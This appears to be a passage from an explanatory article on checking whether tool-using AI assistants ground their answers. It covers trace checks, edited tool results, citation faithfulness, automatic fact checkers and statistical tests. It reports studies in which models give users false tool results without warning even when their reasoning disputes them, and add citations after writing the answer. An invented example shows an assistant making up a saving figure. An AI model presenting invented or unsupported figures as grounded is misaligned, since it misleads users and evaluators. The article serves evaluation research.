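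The agent can write the better note only if it receives the information the note needs. If the tool returns only 16187.43, a model told to include a range could invent one. The developers need to put the test results, the dates and the population into the tool result or the tool's description, and give them a place in the output form.

A range this wide shows that the predictor alone isn't enough to set the price, which may disappoint an employee who wanted one figure. A reader in a hurry could get a shorter version: "Probably between $8,000 and $24,000, with $16,000 as the model's best estimate." Putting the range first might keep readers from focusing too much on the single figure, although that too is untested here.

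## Checking one answer for grounding, step by step

In this invented example, a homeowner asks an assistant what a heat pump would cost her. The assistant can search the web and call a statistical predictor trained on past installations. It answers:

> The council's grant pays 30% of the cost of a heat pump, up to 5,000. Installation in your house will cost about 14,200, so you would pay about 9,900 after the grant. You should also save about 640 a year on heating.

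The grant terms come from a web page and the 14,200 comes from the predictor. The model calculated the 9,900 from both, and it made up the 640. A reader can't tell from the wording which number is made up.

### Reading the trace

The trace contains two calls. The search returned an extract from the council's website with the terms of the grant. The predictor took the type of house and its floor area and returned 14183.62.

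An evaluator first confirms that each call ran and returned a usable value, then compares the inputs with what the homeowner wrote. If the model had entered a floor area of 210 square metres instead of 110, the predictor would have priced a house of the wrong size, and the later steps could still look correct.

Next, the evaluator searches the tool results for each number in the answer, allowing for rounding. "About 14,200" is rounded to the nearest hundred, so the tool result should lie between 14,150 and 14,250.

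| Claim | What the trace contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grant pays 30%, up to 5,000 | The same terms, in the search result | Matches |
| Installation will cost about 14,200 | 14183.62, from the predictor | Matches after rounding, but "will cost" presents an estimate as a fact |
| The homeowner would pay about 9,900 | 70% of 14,183.62 is 9,928.53 | Matches after recalculation |
| She would save about 640 a year | Nothing about heating bills | No support |

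An evaluator who tries enough formulas on a few starting numbers will eventually get 640 by coincidence, so they should accept only a calculation that the answer describes or clearly implies.

Software can do much of this checking. Gurram's trace checker tests whether the model called the right tools with the right inputs, whether the calls made the intended changes (such as adding one event to a calendar), and whether the values in the answer match the correct tool results. It accepts exact copies, averages, ranges and converted units. When Gurram removed the allowance for averages and ranges, the share of answers that passed fell from 46.8% to 45.0%.

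Gurram also built a cruder monitor, which did badly. It withheld an answer if it contained a number that no tool had returned. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers for this reason, but in a run without the monitor, the model had got only 24% of those questions wrong, compared with 56% overall. These percentages rely on a simple text comparison that Gurram found unreliable. Still, one clear cause of the false alarms was that the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as claims.

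### Changing the tool result

A number can match a tool result because the model copied it or because the model would have produced it without the tool. To find out which, an evaluator can edit the tool result, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. The table continues the invented example.

| Tool result | Grant | Cost | Cost after grant | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 14,200 | 9,900 | 640 |
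| Grant changed to 25% | 25% | 14,200 | 10,600 | 640 |
| Estimate changed to 20,000 | 30% | 20,000 | 14,000 | 640 |

The grant and the cost both change when the tool outputs change, but the saving stays at 640, so it did not depend on those outputs. If the model had still written 30% after the page changed to 25%, it would have been answering from memory. Its original claim would have matched the page, but the model would probably keep giving 30% if the council later changed the terms.

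The change to 20,000 also exposes a mistake that the trace check missed. The model did not apply the grant's 5,000 limit, so it answered 14,000 when the homeowner should pay 15,000. Its original answer was right only because 30% of 14,184 is about 4,255, which is below the limit.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) gives rules for running this test on retrieved documents. The evaluator replaces a value everywhere it appears in the documents, including their titles, and has the model answer again. If the answer contains only the new value, the model used the documents, and if it contains only the old one, the model relied on memory. The test is inconclusive if the answer contains both values or neither. The evaluator excludes questions that already contain the old value. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies the same idea to law by changing the case or statute that a model cites for its verdict,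 since a citation can be real and accurate even if the verdict does not depend on it.

The replacement value has to be plausible. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results of web searches for 14 models. On average, the models repeated a believable wrong answer 68.0% of the time, but an unrelated one, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, only 12.6% of the time. A model that rejects an absurd value may still have relied on the original, so an absurd replacement can make an answer based on a tool look like one from memory.

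A single rerun can also mislead, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice on the same tasks, with the randomness setting at zero, and about 15% of the answers switched between right and wrong. An evaluator should run both the original and the edited version several times.

If an answer changes when the tool result changes, it depends on that result, but it may still be false. Yang and colleagues also tested questions the models could answer correctly without tools. Believable false search results replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time on average. Without tools, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" when given altered results. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, lost between 33.3% and 40.0% of their right answers. Some models' reasoning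 disputed the false result and even included the correct value, but their final answers gave the user the false one without a warning.

A model that never changed its answer after seeing a tool result would gain nothing from its tools. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested models with both correct and incorrect tool results in *MemToC*. They first had each model answer 542 factual questions from memory, so they knew whether the model, the tool, both or neither was right.

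The tests covered small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the model was wrong and the tool was right, the four models trained to follow instructions used the tool's answer 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. When the model was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. Further training raised that second figure for one of them, Mistral-7B, from 10.9% to 53.4%, but cut its use of correct tool results from 86.0% to 57.9%. A test with only false tool results would have shown the large improvement and missed the decline.

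### Citations added afterwards

The changed-result test also applies to citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also influenced the claim. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds and cites a page that agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this "post-rationalization", and a reader can't detect it by checking the page.

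Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) recommends this order for high-stakes uses because it scored higher on factuality, and recommends writing citations along with the answer where precision matters most. A supporting page helps readers check a claim even if the system found it after writing the answer, but it isn't evidence of where the claim came from.

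Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model built to answer from documents with citations. They took short phrases that the model had written with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents without any supporting facts. Then they had the model answer again. It cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

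This suggests that the model chose some citations by matching words. The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, and the rate of unfaithfulness among the model's ordinary citations could be quite different. Some of the relevant documents may also have partly supported the phrase already.

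Training a model to search does not seem to fix the problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained by reinforcement learning with the models they were built from. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other, the share of citations added after writing the sentence was 3.0 percentage points higher for the trained agent. The training rewarded correct answers and did not take into account whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

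### Checking each claim against sources

A trace contains what the tools returned, which may be false, so an evaluator needs outside evidence to check each claim. A widely used method is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which came with the LongFact questions. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a language model splits an answer into separate claims and writes a Google search for each one. It reads short extracts from the results and uses them to write the next search. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

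The extracts are SAFE's main weakness. If the evidence is in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long page, SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported. It may also accept a false claim because an extract is ambiguous.

HalluHard's judge opens the sources instead. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of search, with five candidate sources in each. In a typical round, it opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words in all, and checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim. If the check is inconclusive, it passes the claim to a language model that can search further.

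Fan and colleagues compared both methods with two postgraduate students, who checked the same claims by hand. The table also includes an OpenAI model with web search. Each figure is the percentage of claims on which the labels agreed.

| Comparison | Whether the source is real and correctly identified | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The two students with each other** | 93.5 | 92.5 |
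| **HalluHard's judge with the students** | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| **OpenAI model with the students** | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| **SAFE with the students** | 94.0 | 81.8 |

This sample is too small to establish that reading full texts helps most with the content of a source, though that is plausible. The students checked about 120 claims from ten answers, all on research questions, which took around ten hours because they had to read the papers. The gap between 81.8% and 87.9% is about seven claims. Even if every claim were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance almost one time in five.

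*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that other automatic checkers also disagree with one another, so much that it concludes no single reported score is trustworthy. It recommends calibrating these checkers against human labels.

In the heat pump example, suppose a line near the bottom of the council's page lowers the grant to 20% for applications after 1 July. The homeowner asks in September, but the assistant's search returns only the top of the page. SAFE would probably retrieve a similar extract and approve the claim, but HalluHard's judge would open the page and should find the line. With a 20% grant, the homeowner would pay about 11,300, not 9,900, so the assistant's answer was wrong even though it matched the tool results and changed when they did.

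Neither method can properly check the predictor's estimate, because no web page gives the cost for this particular house. A checker might find an article that gives a typical range of 10,000 to 18,000 and mark 14,200 as supported, although the article would support 11,000 or 17,000 equally well.

SAFE may also rate the made-up saving of 640 as supported if a website mentions typical savings of 650 a year. HalluHard's judge would probably not check the saving, because it extracts only claims with a reference. The trace is therefore a better check on this claim than either method.

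### Right answers with weak support

The model correctly calculated the homeowner's 9,900 from the tool results, even though it had ignored the limit on the grant. Checking the number alone would not have revealed the mistake. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics and named it "Tool-Induced Myopia".

PyMath is a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python code is useful but not sufficient. A problem might ask for the smallest value an expression can take. A model without code has to derive the minimum, while a model with code may try many inputs and report the smallest result. That answer may be right, but the search does not rule out a smaller result from an untested input.

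Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without code. GPT-5 then compared each model's two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. To keep the comparison about reasoning, the researchers used only solutions with correct final answers. The table's figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, with code | Comparisons won by the unaided solution |
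|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 |
| **o4-mini** | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| **GPT-5** | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| **Average** | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 |

The paper's abstract reports that code raised accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, while unaided models won up to 41.5% more comparisons. These two figures come from different models, although *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary from Megagon Labs, where the researchers work, presents them as a trade-off. The 19.3-point gain was for o4-mini, whose solutions with and without code did about equally well in the comparisons. The 41.5% figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose unaided solutions won 58.6% of comparisons against 41.4%. Code slightly lowered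 that model's accuracy. With Claude Opus 4, code raised accuracy and the solutions that used it won most comparisons, but a separate model that scores each step of a solution rated them lower than the unaided ones (57.8% against 77.9%).

The average lead for unaided reasoning is therefore small. Other measures also provide weak evidence that unaided reasoning is better. Solutions with code left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution and unaided ones left out 46.2%, but a valid solution that uses a different method also leaves out steps. The gap in reasoning generally widened as models made more tool calls, though problems that need many calls may also be harder to explain well.

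Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read the most suspicious solutions themselves, up to ten per model, and found the problem in 54.3% of them. Three automatic measures had already flagged these solutions, so the rate among all correct answers is presumably much lower.

Asking for better reasoning lowered accuracy. When GPT-4.1 was prompted to treat code only as a source of hints, its solutions won 52.7% of comparisons with its ordinary solutions that used code, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to its unaided score. Someone who needs only the number might reasonably prefer the brute-force search. The reasoning matters more when people will reuse the method on another case, such as a house where the grant does reach its limit.

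### Estimates have to be checked in bulk

The trace showed that 14,200 came from the predictor, and the changed-result test showed that the answer depended on it. We can't tell whether the predictor is accurate from either check or, as in the kitchen example, from one final bill. Suppose the predictor also returns a 90% prediction interval, from 11,200 to 17,200 for this house.

The developers can test the intervals on past installations that they kept out of the training data. Suppose they try 100 and find that 70 of the bills fall inside. If each interval really had a 90% chance of containing the bill, about 90 would fall inside, with a standard deviation of

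$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3.$$

A count of 70 is more than six standard deviations too low, and the chance of getting 70 or fewer is about one in 40 million. The predictor is overconfident because its intervals are too narrow. With 70 hits in 100, the true rate is probably between about 60% and 78%.

A smaller test would not have been convincing. With only ten installations, a predictor with accurate 90% intervals would still have seven or fewer hits about 7% of the time.

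The test also shows how much to widen the intervals. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 70% of cases fall within 1.036 standard deviations of the estimate and 90% fall within 1.645, so the developers should make the intervals about 1.59 times as wide. The homeowner's range would grow from 14,200 ± 3,000 to about 14,200 ± 4,800, or 9,400 to 19,000. The developers could then check the wider intervals against a second set of past installations.

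The developers also need to compare the widths of the intervals, since a range from zero to a million would contain nearly every bill, and to check coverage separately for different kinds of houses. Suppose another predictor's 90% intervals contain 90 of 100 bills. If 80 of the houses are modern and 78 of their bills fall inside, then only 12 of the 20 bills for old stone houses do, so the owner of a stone house would get a "90%" interval that has worked 60% of the time.

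### Comparing whole systems

The checks so far show what supports one answer. Testing whether tools make a model more factual requires running the same model on many questions, each with and without tools.

The two runs should also involve similar effort. If the model with tools can make ten calls and revise its answer after each, the unaided model should be allowed to reason and revise about as much. Otherwise, some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The evaluator should report the time and cost of both runs, since they will rarely match exactly.

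Refusals should be counted separately, because a system can reduce its wrong answers just by answering less often. Gurram's monitor withheld answers to 33.5% of GPT-4o-mini's tasks, because of repeated tool errors as well as unmatched numbers. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing which answers to withhold.

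Even those 4 points may not be real. In Gurram's rescoring with his trace checker, the monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. The model without the monitor got 100 of those wrong, fewer than the 130 or so expected if the 186 tasks had been chosen at random. Counting right, wrong and withheld answers separately makes this kind of problem visible.

The final step is to test whether the difference could be chance. In the hypothetical comparison of 200 questions near the start, tools fixed 40 answers and broke 15. McNemar's test uses only those 55 questions, because the other 145 had the same outcome in both runs and don't favour either system. If tools made no difference overall, each of the 55 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15, in either direction, is

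$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{55}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{55} \approx 0.001.$$

Chance would produce such a result about once in a thousand tests, so the improvement is probably real. The gain was 12.5 percentage points, but its size is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 20.

If tools had fixed 100 answers and broken 75, the net gain would still be 25 answers, but the evidence would be much weaker, with $p$ at about 0.07. Random variation between runs adds to both counts, which makes a real gain harder to detect. The test also assumes that the questions are independent, so 200 questions about the same ten web pages would make the result look more certain than it is.

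The test cannot correct for bad labels. Gurram used it on 1,085 pairs of runs to measure the harm from giving a tool one wrong input. By his trace checker's labels, only the run with the wrong input gave a wrong answer in 286 pairs, and only the run with the right input did in 47, so errors rose by 22.0 percentage points. When a panel of three LLM judges labelled the same pairs from descriptions of the tasks, the rise was only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.
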